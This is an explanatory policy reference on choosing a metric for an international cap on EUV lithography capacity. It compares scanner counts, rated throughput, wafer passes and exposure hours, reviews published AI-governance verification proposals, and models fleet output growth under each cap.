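# Scanner count, rated throughput, wafer passes or exposure hours: choosing the metric for a cap on EUV lithography

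## EUV scanners, wafer passes and four ways to state a cap

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints chip patterns on silicon wafers using light of a very short wavelength, 13.5 nanometres. Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of their most advanced chips, including the processors that train and run AI systems and, increasingly, the memory beside them. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the printing machines, called EUV scanners. Chipmakers use these scanners to make all of today's leading-edge AI chips, so an international agreement could limit the growth of AI computing power by capping EUV capacity.

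No cap on EUV lithography is in force. Governments control the trade in chipmaking equipment through export licences. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, describes Dutch and EU rules that require the company to get a licence before it exports certain advanced machines. A licence determines who may receive a machine, but does not limit how many machines exist or how much they print.

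An agreement to cap EUV capacity would have to define it, and it could mean the number of scanners, their combined rated throughput, the wafer passes they complete or their exposure hours. When a chipmaker upgrades a scanner or runs it for more of the week, some of these quantities change and others don't. Few published works compare them directly, so most of the evidence for choosing between them comes from production data, machine specifications and the history of limits on other equipment and activities.

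### One wafer, one pass

A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a fab (a chip factory) builds many chips side by side, one layer at a time. Leading-edge fabs use wafers 300 millimetres across. ASML divides making a layer into seven steps, and only the third takes place in the scanner. The fab first deposits a film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer, then coats it with photoresist, which reacts to light. The scanner projects the pattern onto the resist. Baking and developing fix the pattern, and reactive gases etch away the material that the resist leaves uncovered. The fab may then bombard the wafer with ions to tune its electrical properties, and finally it strips off the remaining resist.

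EUV light is hard to make. ASML's *Light and lasers* describes a generator that ejects droplets of molten tin, about 25 microns wide, at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, and a stronger one vaporizes it into a plasma that emits EUV light. The generator repeats this 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the beam travels through a vacuum and the scanner steers it with mirrors instead of lenses.

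The light carries the pattern of a mask, a blueprint four times larger than the pattern on the chip, and the optics shrink the image onto the wafer. Each image covers a small rectangle called a field. The largest field measures 26 by 33 millimetres on the 0.33-aperture machines that do most EUV printing today, according to ASML. After printing one field, the scanner shifts the wafer and prints the next, until copies cover the whole surface. ASML's speed test for an earlier model, the NXE:3400B, specified 96 fields per wafer. The total area of 96 fields of that size is larger than the wafer (a calculation made for this reference), because the fields at the rim hang over the edge.

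A wafer pass is the exposure of one whole wafer, for one layer, in one EUV scanner. It ends when the scanner has exposed the last field. The wafer then goes on to developing and etching, receives a new film and a new coat of resist, and comes back for another layer. A chip needs 100 or more rounds of printing, according to ASML, but most do not use EUV. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which use longer wavelengths, print the coarser layers, and their exposures do not count as wafer passes here.

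Some EUV layers take more than one pass. If a pattern is too fine for a single exposure, the chipmaker can split it between two or three masks and expose the wafer once for each, which is called double or triple patterning. How often this happens depends partly on the scanner. ASML sells two families, which differ in numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how well the optics gather and focus light. Low-NA scanners (the NXE models) have an aperture of 0.33 and resolve details as small as 13 nanometres. High-NA scanners (the EXE models) have an aperture of 0.55 and resolve details as small as 8 nanometres, but each exposure covers a smaller field. ASML markets the High-NA family partly as a way to reduce double and triple patterning, because one High-NA pass can sometimes replace several low-NA passes.

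### Wafer starts, passes and finished chips

The chip industry usually states the size of a fab in wafer starts per month, the number of blank wafers that enter production each month. ASML, for example, expects the world's capacity for all kinds of chips to grow by an average of 780,000 wafer starts per month each year from 2025 to 2030. It uses wafer passes to report the energy its EUV scanners consume for each exposure, which is 57% less than in 2018, when it shipped the first system for high-volume production.

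Converting wafer starts to passes requires knowing the chip design. If a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month on a process with 20 EUV exposures, its scanners must perform 200,000 passes a month. On a process with 25 exposures, the same 10,000 starts need 250,000 passes. (Both exposure counts are invented for illustration.) A fab that makes only older chips may have many wafer starts and no EUV passes.

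The number of finished chips also depends on the size of each chip and on the yield, the share of chips that work. A large AI processor can fill most of a field, while dozens of small chips fit in the same area, so the computing power produced per pass varies. ASML estimates that turning a blank wafer into finished chips can take up to six months. For a new production line, heise online's *Lithography systems* puts the time from the delivery of a scanner to the arrival of its chips in shops at more than a year. A limit on what scanners do today would therefore take some months to affect the supply of AI chips.

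### Speed on paper and hours in use

ASML sells each scanner with a rated throughput, the number of wafers per hour it can expose under the company's standard test conditions. These now specify 96 full fields and a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. Dose is the light energy that the scanner delivers per unit of wafer area. A higher dose takes longer because the same source has to deliver more light.

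ASML rated an older model, the NXE:3400C, at no fewer than 170 wafers per hour at a dose of 20 mJ/cm², but at 135 at a dose of 30 mJ/cm². By this report's calculation, the 50% higher dose raised the time per wafer from about 21 seconds to about 27, or by 26%. The time rose by less than 50% because the scanner spends part of each cycle loading, aligning and moving the wafer, which takes equally long at any dose. A throughput figure is therefore of little use without the dose, and ratings from different years are comparable only where the doses match.

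ASML's current low-NA model, the NXE:3800E, is rated at 220 wafers per hour, up from 160 for its predecessor, the NXE:3600D. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, gives 230 in an interview in the same annual report. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* attributes the gain to a stronger light source, faster wafer stages and a new wafer handler. A rate of 220 wafers per hour works out to a little over 16 seconds per wafer and about a sixth of a second for each of the 96 fields. The High-NA EXE:5200B reaches 175 wafers per hour, 60% more than its predecessor.

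Chipmakers can gain speed by buying new scanners or by upgrading installed ones. A field upgrade adds new hardware or software that makes an installed scanner faster or more precise. ASML reports that in 2025 it used field upgrades to bring scanners in customers' fabs up to the NXE:3800E's full specification.

Rated throughput describes a scanner while it is running, and no scanner runs all the time. Availability is the share of time a scanner is fit to run. For 2019, AnandTech's *EUV wafers processed and TWINSCAN machine uptime* gives an ASML average of around 75%. Updates accounted for about ten percentage points of the downtime, and customers who postponed them got around 85%. These figures come from an early stage of EUV production and don't indicate availability today, but they show that an upgrade can reduce running time before it adds any.

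Utilization is the share of the available time in which the scanner is processing wafers. An available scanner can still be idle, for example because the coating or etching machines around it have fallen behind or because there are too few orders. The scanner's exposure hours are the hours left after subtracting downtime and idle time. In a 168-hour week, a scanner with 85% availability and an assumed utilization of 90% would log about 129 exposure hours.

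### Why these machines attract attention

EUV scanners are easier to count than most inputs to AI. One company makes them and sells a few dozen a year, and buyers wait a long time for them. Chips are harder to count because many firms design them, and finished processors are small, numerous and easy to ship.

ASML's *Financial performance* lists 48 EUV systems recognized in 2025 sales, 44 of them low-NA and four High-NA, up from a total of 44 in 2024. A system is recognized when ASML books the revenue, which may not be in the year it ships. Growth has since become much faster. ASML (2026) announced in July that its capacity for low-NA systems in 2026 was around 65, that it planned to add 30% for 2027, and that it was investigating another 30% for 2028. By this reference's calculation, those increases would bring capacity to roughly 85 low-NA systems in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

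In October 2026 Fouquet said that ASML's planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet customers' needs, and that the company was looking for ways to exceed the 30% increase for 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). ASML had begun building a second large campus in Eindhoven the month before.

In a video interview that ASML (2026) published with its July results, Fouquet said the company had already received nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and many for 2028. By October, some customers were expressing interest in ordering for 2029 and even 2030. A government or firm that decided today to build up a fleet of EUV scanners would have to order them from ASML and could not get them quickly.

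About 95% of the lithography systems ASML has sold over the past 30 years, including DUV machines, are still in use. If EUV scanners prove as durable, each year's deliveries will mostly add to the installed base (the scanners at customers' sites) rather than replace older machines. A cap agreed in 2027 would therefore apply to a much larger fleet than one agreed in 2024.

Output from that fleet can grow without any deliveries. ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines rose 26% in 2025, to €8.2 billion. ASML attributes the rise to a larger installed base, heavier use of the machines by certain customers and more upgrades to its NXE scanners. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that this revenue reached €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These sums also cover DUV machines and routine maintenance, so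 they do not measure the growth of EUV output, but they do show how much chipmakers will pay to get more from scanners they already own. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in the July interview that much of the upgrade business was now "software led", so an upgrade took little machine time and raised productivity immediately. Nordqvist also points out that the extra speed produces more chips only if the rest of the fab keeps pace.

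### Four units and three tests

An agreement could state its limit on EUV capacity in any of these ways:

- A cap on scanner count would let the parties keep no more than a set number of EUV scanners, counted in machines.
- A cap on rated capacity would limit the sum of the rated throughputs of all their scanners, in wafers per hour under ASML's standard test conditions.
- A cap on wafer passes would limit how many times a year their scanners expose a wafer, in passes per year, with each wafer counting again whenever it returns for another exposure.
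- A cap on exposure hours would limit the time their scanners spend processing wafers, in scanner-hours per year.

A single NXE:3800E counts as one scanner and as 220 wafers per hour of rated capacity, even if it is switched off all year. If it ran for 6,000 hours in the year and averaged 150 wafers per hour (both figures are invented), it would also count as 6,000 exposure hours and 900,000 wafer passes. Scanner count and rated capacity describe the equipment, while passes and hours measure its use over a period, so somebody has to record them as they accumulate.

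The same scanners print chips for phones, games consoles and smart watches, so a cap in any of the four units would also cover those wafers unless the agreement set aside a separate allowance for them.

Three tests help compare the units. The first is whether the cap still limits output after upgrades and heavier use. A chipmaker under a cap has a strong incentive to install faster light sources and better software, and to keep its scanners busy for more of the week. A cap that allows this growth may still be worth having, but its drafters would need to know how much output could grow.

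Another is whether the number can be verified by outsiders, meaning anyone who does not run the fab, such as inspectors under the agreement, other governments or independent researchers. They might draw on shipping records, electricity use, ASML's service data or site visits, and each unit calls for a different mix. Some of the evidence is already public, some belongs to ASML, and some exists only in the chipmaker's production logs.

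The remaining test is whether a chipmaker could game the cap by keeping its reported figure under the limit while increasing its output of AI chips. A firm could do this while reporting every number truthfully, by reorganizing its production so that each counted unit yields more chips. A unit that is easy to verify can therefore still be easy to game.

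## What published proposals would count at chip fabs

Several research groups have published schemes for verifying an international agreement on AI, and most of them cover chip fabs. The schemes are meant to limit AI training, or the data centres where it takes place, rather than lithography. They include fabs because a country that can make AI chips in secret can also train on them in secret. As a result, they describe in some detail how outsiders could watch a fab, but give much less detail on which measure of its capacity to use.

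*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapts nuclear inspectors' methods to accounting for the world's AI chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods, including fab inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is a longer survey that estimates how feasible each mechanism is and how soon it could be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on computations inside data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI.

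| Proposal | What the parties declare or limit | Checks at fabs | Checks on equipment makers and sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | AI chips and the machines that make them | Instruments on machines, monitored gates, floor-plan checks, searches for undeclared machines | Reports of machines, purchase monitoring, perhaps cameras and monitored gates |
| Wasil and colleagues | Training runs and data centres | Visiting or permanent inspectors, floor area, number of lithography machines, chip samples | Customs records |
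| Scher and Thiergart | Chips, production sites and claimed manufacturing capacity | Inspectors, cameras, staff interviews, inventory audits | Supply-chain registry, custody records, shared export controls |
| Harack and colleagues | Chips and their owners | Left to other publications | Tracking of EUV scanners |
| Scher and colleagues | Chips, and possibly their annual production | Monitoring from fabrication to installation, by methods left to an annex | US and Chinese approval for each equipment transfer |

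### Machines, capacity and chips

Machines have the largest role in Baker's scheme. Each state would give an international body the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip and every machine that makes such chips. Baker offers this as evidence that methods from nuclear treaties could work for AI chips, not as a policy suggestion.

The scheme addresses three ways of making chips in secret. A fab could declare its machines but under-report their output, so Baker proposes installing instruments on the machines or their power systems, tracking the fab's purchases of materials and monitoring its gates around the clock. A fab could also hide extra machines in a declared building, so inspectors would search for them and compare the building with its declared layout. Finally, a state could build a fab that it never declares. To detect one, Baker relies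 on satellites, suppliers' sales records and inspections of suspicious sites.

A cap on scanner count would need protection only against hidden machines and hidden fabs. A cap on wafer passes or exposure hours would also depend on the instruments. Baker says these would monitor "production levels" but does not define the term, which could mean wafers, passes or finished chips. A cap on rated capacity could use the declared technical specifications if these included throughput at a stated dose and owners updated them after every field upgrade.

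Wasil and colleagues instead propose that inspectors use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to work out an upper bound on its chip output. They do not spell out the calculation, but it needs more than a machine count. Suppose inspectors find 20 EUV scanners in a fab. If all of them are NXE:3600Ds, rated at 160 wafers per hour, the fab can complete at most 3,200 wafer passes an hour. If they are NXE:3800Es, rated at 220, the maximum is 4,400, more than a third higher (both maximums are calculations made for this reference). The bound on chip output also depends on how many passes each wafer needs and how many chips it yields.

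Scher and Thiergart say inspectors should check that fabs "have the manufacturing capacity claimed" and are not making or distributing chips without authorization. Inspectors would therefore check capacity against the fab's own claim. Scher and Thiergart don't say whether that claim should be in wafer starts, chips or something else, and the unit affects what an inspector has to look at. A claim in wafer starts, for example, would leave out the number of EUV passes. Scher and Thiergart also suggest tracking EUV scanners through the supply chain, which they think could prevent covert chip production for years.

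Harack and colleagues would track the scanners only to find all the fabs that matter. No fab can do EUV printing without a scanner, so a complete list of scanner locations is also a list of EUV fabs. They then refer readers to other work on the chip supply chain and don't discuss how much each fab may print.

The draft treaty comes closest to a production cap. Under its Article VI, a technical body would monitor AI chips from fabrication until they are installed in declared data centres, and production would stop at any facility where this was not feasible. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could limit total annual production of AI chips. The limit would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but not to build spare production capacity for use after leaving the agreement.

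Scher and colleagues do not settle whether this limit would count chips or computing power. Elsewhere in the draft, they measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single NVIDIA H100 AI processor, which is 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. As a hypothetical example, if a new chip ran four times as fast as an H100, a limit of one million chips a year would allow four million H100-equivalents, while a limit of one million H100-equivalents a year would allow 250,000 of the new chips.

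Their rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter than those for chips. Chip sales between parties would have a presumption of approval, but equipment transfers, even within one country, would need the Executive Council's consensus. The draft's definition of equipment covers lithography, deposition, etching and testing machines, and the notes identify EUV scanners as a key input to monitor. The definition does not mention upgrades, so a chipmaker that used new software to make its existing scanners a third faster would arguably have transferred no equipment. Negotiators would have to close that gap in the annex.

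### EUV in the proposals of 2026

Newer work names EUV more often, but mainly as something to track or deny. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes control over chipmaking equipment, together with monitoring of fab construction and operation, as the "most upstream enforcement point". It lists EUV scanners, photomasks and high-purity silicon wafers among the things to control. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on the draft treaty and keeps its emphasis on chips. Governments would track production closely enough to ensure that only monitored data centres received new chips.

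The best overview is *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals, including all of those in the table except Baker's. Six track chip production and three include fab inspections. Only two, the draft treaty and a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would cap production, and those caps apply to chips. The comparison has no category for limits on the number, speed or use of chipmaking machines.

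Koopmanschap and Barten see a growing role for tracking equipment. Fabs that can make frontier AI chips are currently too large and complex to build in secret. If dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, a smaller and simpler fab might be enough to break an agreement, and controls on known fabs would weaken. Tracking the machines as well as the chips would then strengthen those controls.

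*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to limit the growth of production as well as monitor it. It models a pause between two rival powers in which the stock of computing power keeps growing while frontier development stands still. Each month, a country that cheats can therefore catch up with the frozen frontier faster, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation holds through month 18.9, or through month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. The dates depend on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is general, and it would favour a unit that restrains growth from upgrades as well as from new machines.

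### Export controls and performance thresholds

Governments already regulate lithography machines partly by their performance. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed to restrict sales to China of lithography machines above certain performance thresholds. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the rules still rely too much on what buyers declare. Many controls depend on which production node (generation of chip process) the buyer says the machine is for, or on whether the buyer is on a list of restricted companies.

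Chinese chipmakers have made use of this by buying older immersion DUV machines, which sharpen the image by placing water between the lens and the wafer, and exposing the critical layers two to four times to print finer patterns. SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker, was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022, though it had no EUV scanners. More recently it has tested a machine designed for 28-nanometre chips on 7-nanometre production.

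Fedasiuk and Torres would instead set thresholds for measurable properties of the machine: its wavelength, its aperture, whether it uses immersion, and its overlay accuracy (how precisely it aligns each layer with the one below). Such a rule covers machines that are marketed for older chips but can print newer ones. It also applies to future models from any maker, whereas a list of model names covers them only after someone adds them.

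Field upgrades can also change a scanner after delivery, so the model name on the original invoice may be a poor guide to its present speed. There is some precedent for controlling such changes. A US rule of December 2024 restricted software that could unlock DUV machines for multiple patterning, although Chinese engineers have reportedly continued developing their own tools for the purpose.

Buyers could get around a threshold on complete machines by buying the components separately and assembling them domestically. The American Enterprise Institute report acknowledges this risk and proposes extending the thresholds to vital components later. It prioritizes whole machines because assembling one from parts is much harder than buying one. It also proposes basing a servicing ban on the machine's specifications rather than its owner's identity, which would extend the controls to machines already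 in China.

This approach is limited as a model for an EUV cap, though, because a threshold determines which machines a rule covers, not how much they may print. Fedasiuk and Torres do not include throughput in their list of four properties. An upgrade that took an EUV scanner from 160 to 220 wafers per hour could leave its wavelength and aperture unchanged. Negotiators who wanted to cap rated capacity would have to add throughput at a fixed dose to the specifications, then sum it over all the scanners.

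The report itself uses throughput to estimate quantities. It estimates that Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024, most of them rated at 275 to 330 wafers per hour, and puts each machine's theoretical maximum at 2.4 million passes a year. A calculation made for this reference shows that this maximum assumes a machine rated at 275 wafers per hour runs every hour of the year, so real output would be lower. From these figures, the report concludes that the 90 machines could sustain several million wafer starts, an estimate that required machine speed, running hours and exposures per wafer as well as the number of machines.

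### The case for counting chips

Most of the proposals focus mainly on chips, with good reason. Scher and Thiergart argue that chips are closer to what an AI agreement regulates. They are arguing against tracking data centres, most of which do no AI work, but the same point applies equally to scanners, which also print phone chips. AI chips are also fairly easy to tell apart from other chips at present. Scher and colleagues point to their large high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory mounted beside the processor) and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices.

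A chip count, unlike a cap on EUV capacity, also covers chips made without EUV scanners. Huawei, SMIC's main customer, aims for 1.6 million processor dies in 2026, and the American Enterprise Institute report expects China's DUV machines to be able to print them. An EUV cap would miss little for now, since the same report puts China's output at 1–2% of the US-led industry's capacity and cites yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. It would miss more if it were tight enough to make expensive DUV production worthwhile, so it would probably need a companion rule for advanced DUV machines.

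Baker uses a standard sampling argument to show that inspection could work even with a very large number of chips. If a violation requires M chips out of a declared stock of N, inspectors must examine about ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N) randomly chosen chips to have a probability p of finding at least one of the M. Baker deliberately assumes an enormous stock of 2.5 billion chips and a violation that needs 100,000 of them for a year. A 90% chance of detection then requires about 58,000 examinations a year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. For a stock of that size and the same violation, the formula gives about 460 examinations a year (calculated for this reference).

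But sampling works only on chips that someone has declared. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners. An agreement that counts chips as they leave the fab avoids this problem for new chips, but not for those already sold. The problem is smaller for EUV scanners, even old ones, because ASML knows where it delivered them.

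The definition of an AI chip is another weak point. Scher and Thiergart take their definition from US export controls, which use total performance, performance density and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. They note that the US government had to revise its criteria after the first version became hard to apply as chips changed. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. A cap on wafer passes avoids this problem because every pass counts the same, whatever the pattern on the mask.

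Trade secrets are another obstacle to checking chips in detail. Harack and colleagues warn that chipmakers, chip designers and their governments would resist joint verification of leading-edge production because it could reveal how they stay ahead. No known method can image a finished chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, so inspecting finished chips instead would not solve the problem. Secrecy is the strongest objection where inspectors need to know what a chip does. Counting sealed packages would reveal much less, and counting scanners perhaps less still, although logs of individual wafer passes could expose a fab's process and orders.

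The strongest argument for limiting machines is that it would slow a country's expansion of chip output if an agreement broke down. Scher and colleagues make this argument when explaining their stricter rules for equipment. AI chips typically last only a few years, but the capacity to make them can supply new ones for many years, so they worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. A limit on chip output alone would not prevent this. If a country's fabs could make three million AI chips a year but the agreement allowed one million, the country could leave and begin tripling its output with scanners it already had. The first extra chips would emerge within months. A country whose scanners could support only one million would first have to obtain more machines or upgrade the ones it owned.

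## How much output could grow under each cap

A chipmaker that cannot get more scanners can still print more wafers by running its existing ones longer, making them faster or using less light on each wafer. The four caps differ in which of these methods they allow, and a short model of how a scanner spends its time shows how much each method could increase output.

### The seconds in a wafer pass

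The wafer overhead is the time for steps such as loading and aligning, which take equally long however many fields the scanner prints. Adding the time to expose each field and step to the next, all in seconds, gives:

wafers per hour = 3,600 / (wafer overhead + fields × (exposure time + stepping time))

Exposure time here means the seconds of light on one field, not the exposure hours of a cap, which also include loading and stepping. It depends on the dose and on how much light reaches the wafer:

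exposure time = dose × field area / light power at the wafer

Exposure time is proportional to dose divided by source power, so *High-NA EUV lithography enabling Moore's law in the next decade* (van Schoot, Troost et al., 2017) plots throughput against source power divided by dose. Below a certain dose, reducing it further saves no more time, because the wafer and mask move during the exposure and their stages have a top speed.

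Kazuya Ota and colleagues drew up a time budget of this kind around 2005, in a companion chapter to Bakshi's *EUV Source Technology*. Their planned scanner took 36 seconds per wafer, or 100 wafers per hour, with 27 seconds spent moving and handling the wafer and only nine exposing its 89 fields. But they assumed a dose of 5 mJ/cm². At today's standard dose of 30 mJ/cm², the exposures would take 54 seconds and the same scanner would process 44 wafers per hour (calculated for this reference).

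In that budget the source supplied 115 watts of EUV light, of which 0.32 watts reached the wafer. Most of the loss occurs at the mirrors. Each absorbs more than 30% of the light, and *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024) counts ten of them in the illumination and projection optics of current scanners. Small improvements multiply across the ten, so if each reflected 68.5% of the light instead of 67.5%, the wafer would receive 16% more (calculated for this reference). *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which ASML raised an NXE:3600D from its rated 160 wafers per hour to 185 with a more reflective collector, the mirror that gathers light from the tin plasma.

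ASML's two ratings for the NXE:3400C make it possible to separate exposure from everything else. The step from 20 to 30 mJ/cm² adds about 5.5 seconds per wafer. If light rather than stage speed limits the scanner at both doses, exposure takes about 16.5 seconds at a dose of 30, and loading, aligning and stepping take another 10.2. At a dose of 60, the same machine would print about 83 wafers per hour instead of 135. (These are calculations made for this reference, and they treat ASML's guaranteed minimum speeds as the true ones.)

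A scanner's output also depends on the number of fields per wafer, which varies with the chip. In *Laser-produced plasma source productivity*, Hosler modelled EUV capacity for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. ASML's standard wafer at the time had 96 exposures at a dose of 20. Hosler's product wafers had fields 18 millimetres wide instead of 26, and needed 127 exposures at a dose of 40. He counted each one as about three standard wafers. A chip designer can therefore raise the throughput of an unmodified scanner by filling more of each field.

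High-NA scanners print half-size fields, so each wafer needs about twice as many. Each field takes half as long to expose, but the scanner has to step between fields twice as often. Van Schoot and colleagues planned to make up the lost time with a wafer stage that accelerates twice as fast and a mask stage that accelerates four times as fast. They expected such a scanner to need a 500-watt source to print 150 wafers per hour at a dose of 60 mJ/cm².

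### From seconds to a year

A year has 8,760 hours, so the output of a fleet is:

annual passes = scanners × 8,760 × share of hours spent processing × actual wafers per hour

Hosler assumed 73% availability and 90% utilization, which makes the share of hours spent processing 66%.

A scanner's actual throughput can be well below its rated throughput. Finer patterns generally need higher doses than ASML's standard test uses. The NXE:3800E's rating also assumes a clean collector, as Maas and colleagues note, but collectors don't stay clean. In Hosler's model, the collector loses 0.2% of its reflectivity for every billion pulses of light, which cuts output from 1,622 wafers on the first day to 1,604 on the fifth.

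Many factors that determine the actual rate are outside the scanner. A more sensitive resist needs less light. Some new mask materials also reduce the light needed, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Key Technologies To Extend EUV To 14 Angstroms*. Fabs can protect the mask from particles with a pellicle, a thin film that the light crosses twice. The best pellicle Hosler considered let through 86% of the light per crossing, while Maas and colleagues show a roadmap to more than 94%. Going from 86% to 94% would deliver 19% more light to the wafer (calculated for this reference), with no change to the scanner or its rating.

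Output depends on the product of four factors: the number of scanners, their rated throughput, the share of hours they spend processing wafers, and the ratio of their actual to rated speed. A cap on scanner count limits only the number of machines. A cap on rated capacity limits the number of scanners multiplied by their rated throughput, and a cap on hours limits the number of scanners multiplied by the share of hours they spend processing. A cap on wafer passes limits the product of all four factors.

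### A fleet of 100 scanners

Take an invented fleet of 100 scanners that process wafers 70% of the time, at 75 wafers per hour. They complete 100 × 8,760 × 0.70 × 75 passes a year, or 46.0 million. An agreement then freezes the fleet at its present level in one of the four units, and the owner looks for ways to print more. Better maintenance and scheduling raise processing time to 85%. An upgrade raises both rated and actual speed by 20%, which takes the actual rate from 75 to 90 wafers per hour. A more sensitive resist takes it from 90 to 100. (All results for this fleet and its variants are calculations made for this reference.)

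Under a scanner count, the owner keeps all 100 machines and makes every change. Output rises to 74.5 million passes, 62% more than before.

Under a rated-capacity cap, each upgraded scanner uses 1.2 times as much of the allowance, so the owner can keep only the equivalent of 83.3 of them. Those machines complete 62.1 million passes, an increase of about 35%. The owner could reach the same total without the upgrade by keeping all 100 scanners, running them longer and using the new resist. The upgrade therefore adds nothing to output under this cap, though it may save floor space and labour.

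An hours cap holds the fleet to the 613,200 hours it ran before. At 100 wafers per hour, that allows 61.3 million passes, 33% more than before. Running each scanner longer does not raise this total, because 82 scanners running 85% of the time would use up the hours.

Under a pass cap, output stays at 46.0 million. The owner can still make all the changes, but they only reduce the number of scanners needed for that output from 100 to 62.

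| Cap | New scanners | Field upgrades | More uptime | Better resist or lower dose | Growth in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner count | Only as replacements | Raise output | Raises output | Raises output | 62% |
| Rated capacity | Only within the same total rating | Use up allowance | Raises output | Raises output | 35% |
| Exposure hours | Share the same hours | Raise output | Uses up allowance | Raises output | 33% |
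| Wafer passes | Share the same passes | No effect on the limit | No effect on the limit | No effect on the limit | 0% |

Replacing an old scanner with a faster model has the same effect as an upgrade. Under a cap on scanner count, the owner would want every permitted machine to be the newest model available.

An hours cap also rewards moving work to faster machines. Suppose half of the original fleet averaged 60 wafers per hour and the other half 90. Without buying or upgrading anything, the owner could run the fast half 85% of the time and the slow half 55%. Total hours would stay the same, but output would rise by 4%.

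These figures are upper limits for the fleet described, since the rest of the fab may not keep pace and orders may fall short.

### When the hours and rated-capacity caps change places

The 33% and 35% results are close only because processing time and rated speed grow by similar percentages in the example, 21% and 20%. The resist helps equally under both caps. The hours cap allows more growth than the rated-capacity cap whenever rated speed rises by a larger percentage than processing time.

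If the upgrade adds 30% instead of 20% and everything else stays the same, output can grow by 75% under a scanner count and by 44% under the hours cap. Under the rated-capacity cap it can still grow by 35%, because the larger upgrade uses up the allowance sooner.

Over a long agreement, the hours cap is likely to be the looser one. A fleet that already processes wafers 70% of the time can increase output by at most 43% by running nonstop. Ratings could rise by more. ASML has tested a 1,000-watt light source, up from 600 watts, and heise online's *EUV Lithography* projects that it will bring scanners to 330 wafers per hour by 2030, about 50% more than the NXE:3800E. Speed grows less than the 67% increase in power because stronger light shortens only the exposures. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (Van Gerven, 2026) projects an eventual 400 to 500 wafers per hour.

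The order could reverse under a short agreement, especially for machines that are still unreliable. The High-NA EXE:5200B has met its main specifications, but its availability is below that of mature production equipment, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end*. A fleet with many such scanners could produce much more if they broke down less often, and a rated-capacity cap would not limit that increase.

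Outsiders may not know whether a fleet's scanners are slow or just often idle. Chen (2026), in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, reads a filing by the memory maker SK hynix as an order for about 40 scanners. If 20 of them serve a new line that prints five EUV layers on 100,000 wafers a month, each completes about 830 passes a day. A scanner could reach that by printing 43 wafers per hour with 80% uptime, or about 174 wafers per hour with 20% uptime.

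If the scanners are slow, lower doses could speed them up under either the hours cap or the rated-capacity cap. If they mostly stand idle, the hours cap would still limit output, but the rated-capacity cap would leave room for roughly four times the output. Chen's estimate is a weak guide to real production, since a company may order machines well before it needs them, but any estimate that starts from total output and the number of machines leaves it unclear whether the scanners are slow or idle.

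The 100-scanner example also assumes that an upgrade raises rated and actual speed by the same percentage. Whether it does depends on the dose the fab uses. For example, a fab might run the NXE:3400C at a dose of 60 mJ/cm², while ASML rates it at 30. A light source 50% stronger would raise the rating by 26%, from 135 to 170 wafers per hour, but the fab's actual speed by 34%, from 83 to 112. Halving the time for loading, aligning and stepping would instead raise the rating by 24% and the actual speed by 13%.

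A fab under a rated-capacity cap would therefore prefer stronger light to faster stages. In this case, it would print about 7% more even after retiring enough scanners to stay within the cap. (The dose comparison is this reference's own calculation.) Negotiators could reduce the gap by rating scanners at a dose closer to what fabs use, but no single dose would suit every layer.

### Caps set above current output

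Negotiators might set a cap above the present level, for example to make room for scanners that chipmakers have already ordered. Such a cap limits nothing until the fleet grows to reach it.

Suppose the 100-scanner fleet has a cap of 60 million passes, 30% above its current output. Running the scanners longer would raise output to 55.8 million passes, which is still under the cap. Adding the 20% upgrade would otherwise raise it to 67.0 million, so the fleet would reach the cap partway through the upgrade. After that, no change to the machines could increase output.

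Headroom in a scanner count allows a larger increase in output, because every extra machine benefits from the other improvements. A cap of 130 scanners also leaves 30% headroom, but 130 scanners that run longer, print faster and use the better resist would complete 96.8 million passes a year, 110% more than the original fleet.

An annual cap of 876,000 hours would let 100 scanners run every hour of the year. This is looser than a limit of 100 scanners, because no scanner runs nonstop. At 85% processing time, the owner could add 17 machines before reaching the cap.

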